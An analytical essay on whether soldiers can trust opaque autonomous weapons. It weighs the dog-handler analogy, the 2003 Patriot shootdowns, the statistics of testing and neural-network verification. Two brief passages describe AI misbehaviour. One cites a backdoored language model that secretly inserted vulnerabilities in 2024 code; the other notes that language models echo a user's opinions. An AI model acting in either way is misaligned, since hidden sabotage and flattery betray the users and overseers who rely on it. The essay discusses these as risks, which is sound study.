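Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash* reported in 2020 that some soldiers in DARPA and Army trials relied on their robots too little. They tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots, which slowed the machines' reactions and restricted their tactics. Constant orders also require a constant radio link, and an enemy can trace a transmitter and bomb it.

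Breaking Defense considered the loss of tactics the most insidious problem, because a robot that is continuously directed does only what its operator can think of. Reinforcement learning programs have found winning moves in chess, Go and the video game StarCraft that no human player had imagined. They find these moves by playing thousands or millions of games, and most of the strange ideas they try fail. An Army researcher whose team had run hundreds of thousands of virtual fights said of such a program, "You probably don't want to expect it to behave just like a human."

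This advice is hard to reconcile with the hope that familiarity will produce trust. Soldiers get to know a machine by learning what to expect from it, but part of the military value of these programs is that they do things nobody expects. In a simulator, soldiers can see many of these surprises before lives are at stake. On the ground, a soldier who sees a robot leave the planned route has seconds to decide whether it has found a better one or mistaken a shadow for a ditch.

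The soldiers' caution may also have been reasonable. Slower reaction times measure the seconds they lost by intervening but not the bad actions they prevented, and both are needed to judge whether they intervened too much. DARPA has given robots more independence since those trials. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports an experiment in which four ground vehicles detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

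### Wood's case for handlers

The philosopher Nathan Wood, whose account of trust distinguishes a machine's performance from its moral qualities, has made the fullest argument for relying on familiarity. He starts from the claim that people are opaque too. Soldiers can't see how a comrade reaches a decision, yet they trust each other with their lives.

This premise is weak on its own. Soldiers can ask each other questions and can predict much of what a comrade will do by imagining what they would do themselves, but neither helps much with a neural network. Wood accepts that machines do not behave like people or earn trust as people do, and therefore turns to animals.

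Wood's main example in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) is a combat assault dog. Armies train such dogs intensively and pair each one with a person who knows it well. The dogs are usually predictable, but they can still act on their own and occasionally do something nobody wanted. Wood expects the same of a well-developed opaque system. Training shapes the behavior of both dogs and opaque systems. In the 2026 paper, one Labrador has learned to retrieve game and another to assist a blind person. Both will obey "fetch", but the first will charge through whatever is in the way, while the second will look after its owner.

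The next premise is that knowing a dog well makes a handler good at predicting it. Wood can tell apart at least six ways that his dog, Buddy, sniffs. One means that Buddy is generally curious. Another means that he is looking for food he knows is there, and he then needs a leash at once, because some human food can kill a dog. Wood could tell a stranger that the dangerous kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" An animal psychologist might know more than Wood about why dogs sniff and still be worse at predicting Buddy.

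Wood weakens this step in a footnote to the later paper, conceding that trust born of familiarity may not translate directly into accurate prediction and that a handler also needs some technical knowledge. Owners are not always good at predicting their pets, though they may notice when something is off. That is a smaller claim than the one about the psychologist. Noticing that something is off gives a commander a reason to stop a robot, but it doesn't help the commander decide whether to send it into a town in the first place.

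Wood concludes from these premises that soldiers should act as handlers of opaque systems and stop thinking of themselves as users. A handler would start working with the system during its training, see the data and the mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, the handler would decide when to "take off the leash" and would answer for the result, as a dog handler does. Afterward, the handler would help the technicians find faults and have some say in any retraining. An army that buys a finished product and issues it to a unit leaves out most of these steps.

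### Who needs the explanations

Wood thinks explanations are mainly useful to the engineers who design and repair a system. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read its explanations as it works. Reading them in advance doesn't help either, since nobody knows which objects it will encounter, from what angle and in what light. A list of everything that might affect its decisions would be too long to use, and a shorter list might omit the factor that matters.

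When a person supervises the weapon, a brief explanation can leave out the cause of an error, and a full one takes too long to read. Wood cites Rudin's example of two nearly identical saliency maps, one meant to explain why an animal would be labelled a Siberian husky and the other why it would be labelled a flute. An army given explanations may also assume that anyone with general training can switch between systems, or that a system is safe to deploy because it has been labelled explainable.

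Wood uses the USS Vincennes as an example of a disaster that explanations would not have prevented. In 1988 the crew of this American cruiser mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 civilians. Wood attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. The software was probably too complicated for the crew to follow, but engineers understood it, so the case is good evidence that people can misuse a system that experts understand. It does little to support trust based on familiarity, since a crew can know its equipment well and still trust it too much. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator study that also suggests this, in which more experienced pilots noticed fewer automation failures.

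By 2026 Wood had become somewhat more favorable to explanations. In the later paper, Wood says they could help a handler who already knows the system, but could also dull the handler's intuition and create a false sense of security. Wood leaves the question to experiments with real teams. In one fairly simple design, one group of soldiers would take part in a robot's training, another would receive the finished robot with an explanation display, and a third would get both. All three would have to decide when to stop the robot. Wood offers no such comparison, so the claim that handlers would outperform informed users rests on the analogy with working dogs.

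### What courts trust in a police dog

Police dogs are another test of the analogy, because judges have had to decide when a dog's alert is good evidence. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), Florida's highest court had required records of how often a drug-detection dog called Aldo had been wrong in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that if a dog has done well in a controlled test, a court can normally presume that its alert justifies a search, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary.

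The Court reasoned that field records are misleading. Officers never learn about the drugs a dog missed, and an alert on an empty car may mean the dog smelled something the owner had already removed. In a test, the trainers know where the drugs are. The ruling gives Wood some support, since nobody had to explain why the dog alerted. But the Court relied on tests with known answers, and it didn't treat the handler's feel for the dog as a substitute.

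That feel can also mislead. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) had 18 teams of dogs and handlers search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. In some searches, they told the handlers that a piece of paper marked the target. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all false, with more at the marked spots than where the researchers had hidden food or toys to interest the dogs. Either the dogs picked up cues from their handlers or the handlers saw the alerts they expected to see.

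A soldier's posture doesn't affect how a network labels camera images. But a soldier who expects an ambush may still read an ambiguous warning as a real one, and a language model can pick up the user's opinion from the wording of a question. The Army's robots are also moving toward language input, and the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* reports that they can now understand and respond to natural language. An army that wants to use its handlers' gut feelings could test handlers as it tests dogs, by staging scenes in which the handler doesn't know the right answer and recording how often the handler steps in at the right moment.

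### Whether predictability is enough

In *Trust but Verify* (2018), Heather Roff and David Danks distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on whether something is predictable and reliable, and it suits any artifact, from a rifle to a truck. The other is the trust people have in one another, which depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions.

Roff and Danks argue that the first kind of trust cannot support reliance on a fully autonomous weapon, because a weapon that has to adapt its behavior to complex and changing situations won't be predictable enough. Soldiers would need the second kind, but the way armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons gives soldiers no chance to develop it.

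Wood's partial answer is that the uncertainty about what a drone will do in an unmapped tunnel comes from the tunnel. Nobody can say in advance what a soldier would do there either, or even a simple program whose output follows strictly from its input. A handler needs to know what the drone will do if it meets a locked door or a child, and can learn that through extensive training and testing. Wood adds that the law of war already rules out weapons whose effects soldiers can't control, so an egregiously unpredictable one should never reach a unit.

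This works for doors and children that resemble those in training. Roff and Danks are concerned with the ones that don't. A person who understands a comrade's values can guess what the comrade will do in a situation new to both of them, and a dog handler can make similar guesses from the dog's fear, hunger and loyalty. Nobody yet knows how to read comparable dispositions from a neural network. Wood admits that it is unclear how an AI system could even be sincere.

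Although the two positions differ in theory, they are closer in practice. Both would change how soldiers train with machines, and Wood cites Roff and Danks as making similar points about animals. How much their disagreement matters depends on the machine's job. RoMan moves debris within an area chosen by an operator, and a soldier could learn most of what it does in a few weeks. But a weapon that chooses its own route, targets and timing against an enemy trying to fool it will constantly face new situations.

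### Copies, updates and errors no dog would make

Dogs also differ from one another, which makes it less likely that many of them will make the same mistake at once. Suppose a unit has 50 dogs, each with an independent 2 percent chance of reacting wrongly to a certain kind of scene. On average one dog will get it wrong, and the chance that ten or more will do so together is about one in 20 million. Suppose instead that the unit has 50 robots running the same network, which misreads 2 percent of such scenes. If all 50 meet the same scene and receive much the same sensor data, there is a 2 percent chance that all of them will get it wrong.

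Wood recognizes that a network connection can spread one failure across many combat platforms, and concludes that handlers must control such systems more tightly than they control dogs. But tighter control brings back the delays and reliance on radio links of the DARPA and Army trials. It also works only if a handler notices the first failure before the others happen, which is unlikely when 50 robots are looking at the same decoy. Identical robots do have one advantage over dogs, because what a handler learns about one is true of every other robot with the same software and sensors, and a fix for one can be applied to all.

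The advantage of familiarity lasts only until the next update. A dog also changes as it ages and learns, but slowly and usually with its handler present. A new version of a network can be installed overnight and behave differently in situations nobody thought to check. Wood's 2024 argument excludes systems that keep learning during a mission, because they would be much less predictable. The Army is interested in such systems nonetheless. An article from DVIDS, the US military's media service, gives the example of a robot that knows how to cross a danger area but has never crossed a river with its present load. It also quotes a 2019 warning from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, that "challenges remain for continual certification" of systems that learn over their lifetime.

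Wood's proposal that handlers take part in retraining deals with some of this, because they will know what the engineers changed and why. But a handler who knows that the engineers added 10,000 pictures of rivers still hasn't seen how the new version behaves at a river, and so has to become familiar with it again. To help with this, a unit could run the same exercises after every update and go back to the old version if the handler's predictions start to fail.

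Familiarity also leads soldiers to become attached to their robots. Wood cites reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who brought a damaged robot to the repair shop in tears and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one. Robots are sent so that soldiers don't have to take such risks. Wood proposes pairing the handler with the program and treating each robot body as expendable. Soldiers might accept this, though the one in the repair shop seems to have been attached to the body.

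Dogs and machines make different kinds of errors, and this is the hardest part of the analogy to repair. Dogs make mistakes out of fear, excitement or distraction, and a person who has lived with dogs can often see the mistake coming. The causes Wood lists for a machine's mistakes are programming errors, electronic warfare, bad training data, and data that an enemy has poisoned. Unlike a dog's mistake, which is usually isolated, a machine's may be a sign of a wider fault. Handlers would therefore have to learn new warning signs, and Wood wants them to do so by attacking their own systems during training.

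That should work for weaknesses that show up under rough treatment, such as a robot losing its way when someone jams its radio, but it won't reliably expose a deliberately hidden trigger. A programmer who had worked every day of 2023 with the language model that inserted vulnerabilities only in 2024 would have known it very well and had no reason to suspect it.

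## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003: what a good test record does not show

Armed forces rarely have time to get to know a weapon through long use, so they rely mostly on tests. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defense system, had been tested many times before the invasion of Iraq began in March 2003. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch the screens. A computer sorts whatever the radar detects into categories such as aircraft or ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

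*Blue On Blue* (Riggs 2004) quotes an Army general who said the month before the invasion of Iraq that he was "very comfortable" with the newest version of the Patriot after "numerous test shots". US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which were all the missiles that threatened the areas the units were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight of these as successes and one as a probable success. In the other two engagements, the units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

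### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions.

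The computer made this classification using written criteria that covered an object's flight profile and whether it answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Engineers had made the criteria very broad to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

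The Tornado didn't respond to the battery's IFF challenge. Its IFF equipment had passed a ground check but had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery couldn't try a second, unencrypted code because nobody had loaded those codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighboring battery's radio and had poor information about the surrounding airspace.

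The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and got no reply to their IFF challenge. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the US Army's efforts to fit the system to its operators, says they had less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, says three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the aircraft. These figures may measure different intervals. The inquiry concluded that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators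 found no negligence.

Patriot ran conventional software, not a neural network, and an engineer could have explained its output briefly and faithfully by saying that the flight profile matched and there was no IFF reply. This explanation would hardly have helped the crew, who already knew that the IFF challenge had failed. They needed to know that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could meet the same criteria on its way in to land. The readable rules were more useful afterward, when investigators could identify the criteria that were too broad.

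### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before each shot. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that units left their computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On April 2, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to an aircraft carrier when a ballistic missile symbol appeared on a Patriot battery's screens. Riggs, a television reporter who had traveled with the unit before the shootdown, reconstructed the event from unnamed sources, who told him that several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile and that it was predicted to hit the battery's own position. With seconds left, an officer at the battalion's command post ordered the battery to bring its launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to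 prepare for a shot, but because the computers were in automatic mode, the order had the effect of an order to fire. The battery fired before anyone had opened the display of the target's speed, which would have shown whether it was flying like a missile or an aircraft.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official finding that two batteries and the command post all mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a false track where there was nothing, and that the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears its target, then searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. According to Riggs's sources, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had little to check either account against.

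Agreement between the batteries made the mistake worse. According to the official summary, the matching reports made operators "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile. But batteries with the same type of radar and the same software can make the same error, especially under the same interference. The speed display would have been a better check because it provided a different kind of evidence. About 100 miles to the south, another battery was ordered to fire at the second F/A-18, whose symbol had also changed to a missile. Its officers had more time, so they checked the flight data first and did not fire.

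### What the Board and Hawley concluded

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defense a substantial success and found three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot was also largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust it, which suited this war poorly because there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The Board wanted operators to have more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

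Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's own study of what had gone wrong with the crews. He found that Patriot's test record was worse than it looked. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and operators did not learn about it in training. Developers had assumed that operators would catch such errors, but Hawley writes that nobody had tested that assumption. The successful test shots showed that Patriot could hit a missile, but they gave little evidence about whether it would fire at friendly aircraft.

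There were also warnings in the field. According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but this information did not reach Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs's team watched a contractor burst into a Patriot command post in Kuwait shouting "Don't shoot!" when the screens showed a Navy F-18 as a missile.

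Hawley is less hopeful than the Board about giving operators more control. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from firing until an operator consents. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls this a step back from full automation but warns that poorly trained operators can still leave a system fully automatic in practice. When the Army tested upgraded software, freshly trained crews too often made errors like those of 2003.

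The Air Force responded more strictly after the second shootdown, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to request permission. The rule did no harm in 2003 only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop.

### A crew that acted against correct data

The crew of the USS Vincennes made nearly the opposite mistake in 1988. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the cruiser's Aegis combat system had recorded Iran Air Flight 655 climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported a fighter descending toward the ship, and the captain ordered the crew to fire.

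Wood attributes this disaster partly to overconfidence in Aegis. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats it as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The recordings support the paper's main point, since the data were right and the crew acted against them. It is less clear that anyone rejected the machine's advice, because a sailor who misreads a changing altitude under stress may believe that he is following the data.

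A test of the ship's radar would have found nothing wrong that morning, which strongly supports Hawley's proposal in *Not by widgets alone* that the Army should test a weapon together with its crew and the organization around them. Such a test could catch both a crew that believes a wrong label, as the Patriot crews did, and one that misreads correct data.

### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

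Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days in which Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, software can identify almost every aircraft correctly and still produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose the software recognizes every missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. For every real missile there are 4,000 friendly flights, and the software will report four of them as missiles. When a missile symbol appears, there is therefore an 80 percent chance that it marks a friendly aircraft, even though the software is right about 99.9 percent of such aircraft. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

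| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False reports per real missile | Share of missile reports that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04 | 4% |

If r is the number of friendly flights per missile, f the fraction of those flights that the software mistakes for missiles, and d the fraction of missiles it recognizes, then the share of its missile reports that are false is rf/(rf + d). This share depends on r as much as on f, and r depends on the war rather than the software. In a mass attack with one missile for every four friendly flights, software with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be wrong in about 0.4 percent of its missile reports, so a crew that had learned to trust it would usually be right to fire.

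Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely.

A test can easily miss this problem. If testers fly 50 friendly aircraft past a battery, software that misclassifies one in 1,000 has a 95 percent chance of identifying all 50 correctly.

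The two aircraft lost in 2003 were about one in every 20,000 sorties but 18 percent of the US engagements. The software's error rate must have been higher than one in 20,000, because crews held their fire on many false reports. The day after White's death, according to Riggs, the battery that had fired saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screens at once. It had lost contact with its command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The number of sorties also doesn't measure how many chances the system had to make an error, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. With two million opportunities, an error rate of one in a million would be enough for two shootdowns.

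### How many clean trials are enough

The 3/n rule of thumb for clean trials is an approximation. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the testers need about 4,700 in total.

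Patriot succeeded in all nine of its combat attempts against missiles, which was encouraging, but the sample was small. By the exact binomial formula, its true failure rate could still have been as high as 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

False alarms are much harder to test for. If an army will accept one false alarm for every ten real missiles, then at the 2003 ratio of friendly flights to missiles, the software can misclassify no more than one friendly flight in 40,000. Demonstrating this takes 120,000 flights without a misclassification, nearly three times as many as the whole coalition flew in the war.

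Testing cannot practically show that a failure is very rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, examined software whose failure could bring down an airliner. To show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on 1,000 computers. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming this would also take an impractical amount of testing.

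*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, makes a similar calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If the cars did kill people, as one would expect over such distances, estimating their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

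Few military systems need to fail as rarely as once in a billion hours. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, suggest that a military AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, which an army could manage. But even with many trials, the 3/n rule holds only under certain assumptions, which tend to fail in war.

### What the calculation assumes

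Video frames from the same drone flight show much the same light, terrain and vehicles, so 3,000 frames from 30 flights are not 3,000 independent trials. If the network gets all the frames from a flight right or all of them wrong, the testers effectively have 30 trials and can claim only that it fails less than about 10 percent of the time. In war, a single cause can also produce many errors at once, as radar interference may have done near Karbala.

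The trials must also resemble the conditions in which soldiers will use the system. Patriot crews told Riggs they had never seen anything like the ghost missiles until they operated in Kuwait. Suppose a recognition network fails once in 1,000 times in the desert, where the army tested it, and once in 20 times in towns, where it did not. If a tenth of the network's work is in towns, its overall failure rate is 0.59 percent, almost six times the rate in the tests. More desert trials would only make the army more confident that the rate was 0.1 percent.

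The calculation applies only to the version that was tested, so the count of trials goes back to zero after each update unless engineers can show that the change is harmless. An army that retrains a drone's network every month would have to run about 100 trials a day without a failure to keep supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000. Patriot's upgrade shows why the count should restart, since similar errors appeared in tests of the software meant to prevent them.

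The calculation is least reliable when an enemy chooses the inputs. Suppose one paint pattern in a million makes a network label a tank as a bus. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen patterns has only a 0.3 percent chance of including it. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every tank, and the network will then be wrong every time. Formal verification avoids sampling, at least for requirements that someone can state precisely. No enemy was trying to fool Patriot when it shot down the two aircraft, and the pilots had every reason to want the batteries to recognize them.

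### The case for accepting less evidence

People who favor fielding opaque systems can reply that nobody tests soldiers to this standard either. The British inquiry described the crew that fired on the Tornado as fully trained, yet nobody had first put them through thousands of staged encounters with friendly aircraft. People also shoot at their own side. In a third incident from 2003 in the Board's report, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

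More recently, a US Navy cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own jets after a false identification of an anti-ship cruise missile, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that the suspected shooter was a Kuwaiti fighter. In December 2026, the US military lost an F-16 to what it called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Phillips's *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (2026). These incidents cannot be used to calculate a human error rate, because nobody knows how many correct decisions were made, and faulty equipment may have contributed to some of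 the incidents.

The reply is right that an army should compare a new system with whatever it would replace. If trained crews misidentify one aircraft in 200, about 600 trials without an error are enough to show that a machine does better under the same conditions. But people's performance is easier to predict when conditions change. A soldier who can recognize a truck in the desert will almost certainly recognize one in a town. Long experience with other soldiers supports that expectation, and nobody has comparable experience with a newly trained network.

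Simulation and earlier evidence can reduce the number of live trials. A statistician can count them as m clean trials, which leaves 3,000 − m to run. If an army completes 10,000 simulated flights without a failure and counts every four as one real flight, it has the equivalent of 2,500 trials and needs 500 more. Browne and Bailey also expect simulation to make broad testing more feasible.

It is hard to decide how much a simulated flight should count as evidence, because a simulator can reveal only failures it can reproduce. Before the invasion, a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told the unit Riggs was covering that he could not get the system to reproduce the false missile tracks for training. Even 10,000 clean simulated flights would therefore have provided no evidence about those tracks.

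Earlier evidence can also count against a system. Before the war, the Army had seen Patriot misclassify what it tracked in operational tests, IFF fail in exercises, and false missiles appear on Patriot screens in Jordan and Kuwait. If the Army had taken that evidence into account, it would have demanded more trials or kept the launchers out of automatic mode until someone had explained the false tracks.

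## Collision-avoidance networks for drones: how far a neural network can be proved correct

Formal verification covers every input in a stated range, while testing covers only a sample. Much of what researchers know about applying formal verification to neural networks comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The system compares the drone's course with that of another aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (carry on), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

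### From a table to 45 networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table that the designers of ACAS Xu started with. It sorts encounters by seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table holds about 120 million combinations of these. For each one, a computer scored all five advisories, weighing the risk of collision against the disruption of needless turns. In flight, the software finds the nearest combination and picks the advisory with the best score.

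The table takes up more than two gigabytes, but to fit on older certified aircraft computers it would have to be under about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce the scores. In simulated encounters, the network beat the table on most measures of safety and efficiency because it smoothed over the jumps between table entries. Engineers later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs, five outputs and 300 units.

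A network trained this way only approximates the table. Julian and colleagues' network reproduced 90 to 94 percent of the table's turn advisories. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked five of the 45 networks and found that they matched only 57 to 70 percent of the turn advisories, although they matched at least 92 percent of the "clear of conflict" advisories. The two groups may have used different versions of the table, since Boniol and colleagues' tables cover about 450 million combinations. Boniol and colleagues write that the operational system still relies on certified tables.

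A network also gives an answer for every value between the table's entries. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that no number of simulations could rule out a faulty output somewhere in between, and set out to prove that there was none.

### A property, and a proof small enough to do by hand

A property specifies a range for each input and a condition on the output. It holds if the network's output meets that condition for every combination of inputs within those ranges.

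One of Katz and colleagues' ten properties requires the network to advise a strong right turn when an intruder "is near and approaching from the left". Here the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, between about 11 and 23 degrees to the left of the drone's nose, and flying almost exactly the opposite way. The drone's speed is between 100 and 400 feet per second, and the intruder's is at most 400. For every combination of values in those ranges, "strong right" must get the best score.

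The units in these networks are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. A network with two of them is enough to show how a proof works:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose y must never exceed 1.5. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each unit separately and adds the ranges. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether y can exceed 1.5. The method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x, which can't be 1 and −1 at once.

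Splitting the problem by the sign of x gives the exact answer:

| Case | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | y | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x | 1 |
| x from −1 to 0 | 0 | −x | −x | 1 |

The true upper bound is 1, so the property holds for every x in the range, including all the values nobody tried.

Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula, which a computer can handle easily. But each added unit can double the number of on/off combinations, so a network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

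### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input within the ranges whose output breaks the condition. It treats the number entering each unit and the number leaving it as separate unknowns that may at first differ from what the unit would produce. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear problems, adjusts the unknowns to fit all the other constraints. Reluplex then repairs the units whose two numbers don't match. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, only after repairing the same unit five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is no counterexample and the property holds. Katz and colleagues found that they often had to split on only about a tenth of the units.

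Reluplex took a little over five hours to prove the "strong right" property for the one network it applied to. It also proved, in under eight hours in total, that none of the 42 networks tested for a second property ever advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. It ran out of time on a third property, that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically. It found a counterexample to a fourth property, which confirmed a disagreement with the table that had also appeared in simulations. The researchers planned to retrain the affected network.

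Katz and colleagues also showed why no such program is likely to be fast on every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, like 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. A network can compute this for each of n clauses and add the results, and the total is n only if every clause is satisfied. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, which no known method does. This is a worst-case result, and many networks are much easier to verify.

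### What the tools can handle now

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). The 2026 contest had 13 tools, 553 networks and 3,618 questions, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Three tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Reluplex had needed more than four days to prove one of the ten properties for 41 of the networks.

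The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, first calculates bounds, as interval arithmetic does, but keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It splits into cases only where the bounds are too loose. Its results on six sets of problems show how much depends on the kind of question:

| Network | Parameters | Requirement | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | Flight stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
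| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Advisories suit the encounter | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictor of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate responds sensibly to sensor changes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives a tiny change to the picture | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognizers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives changes of five sizes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
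| Large image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

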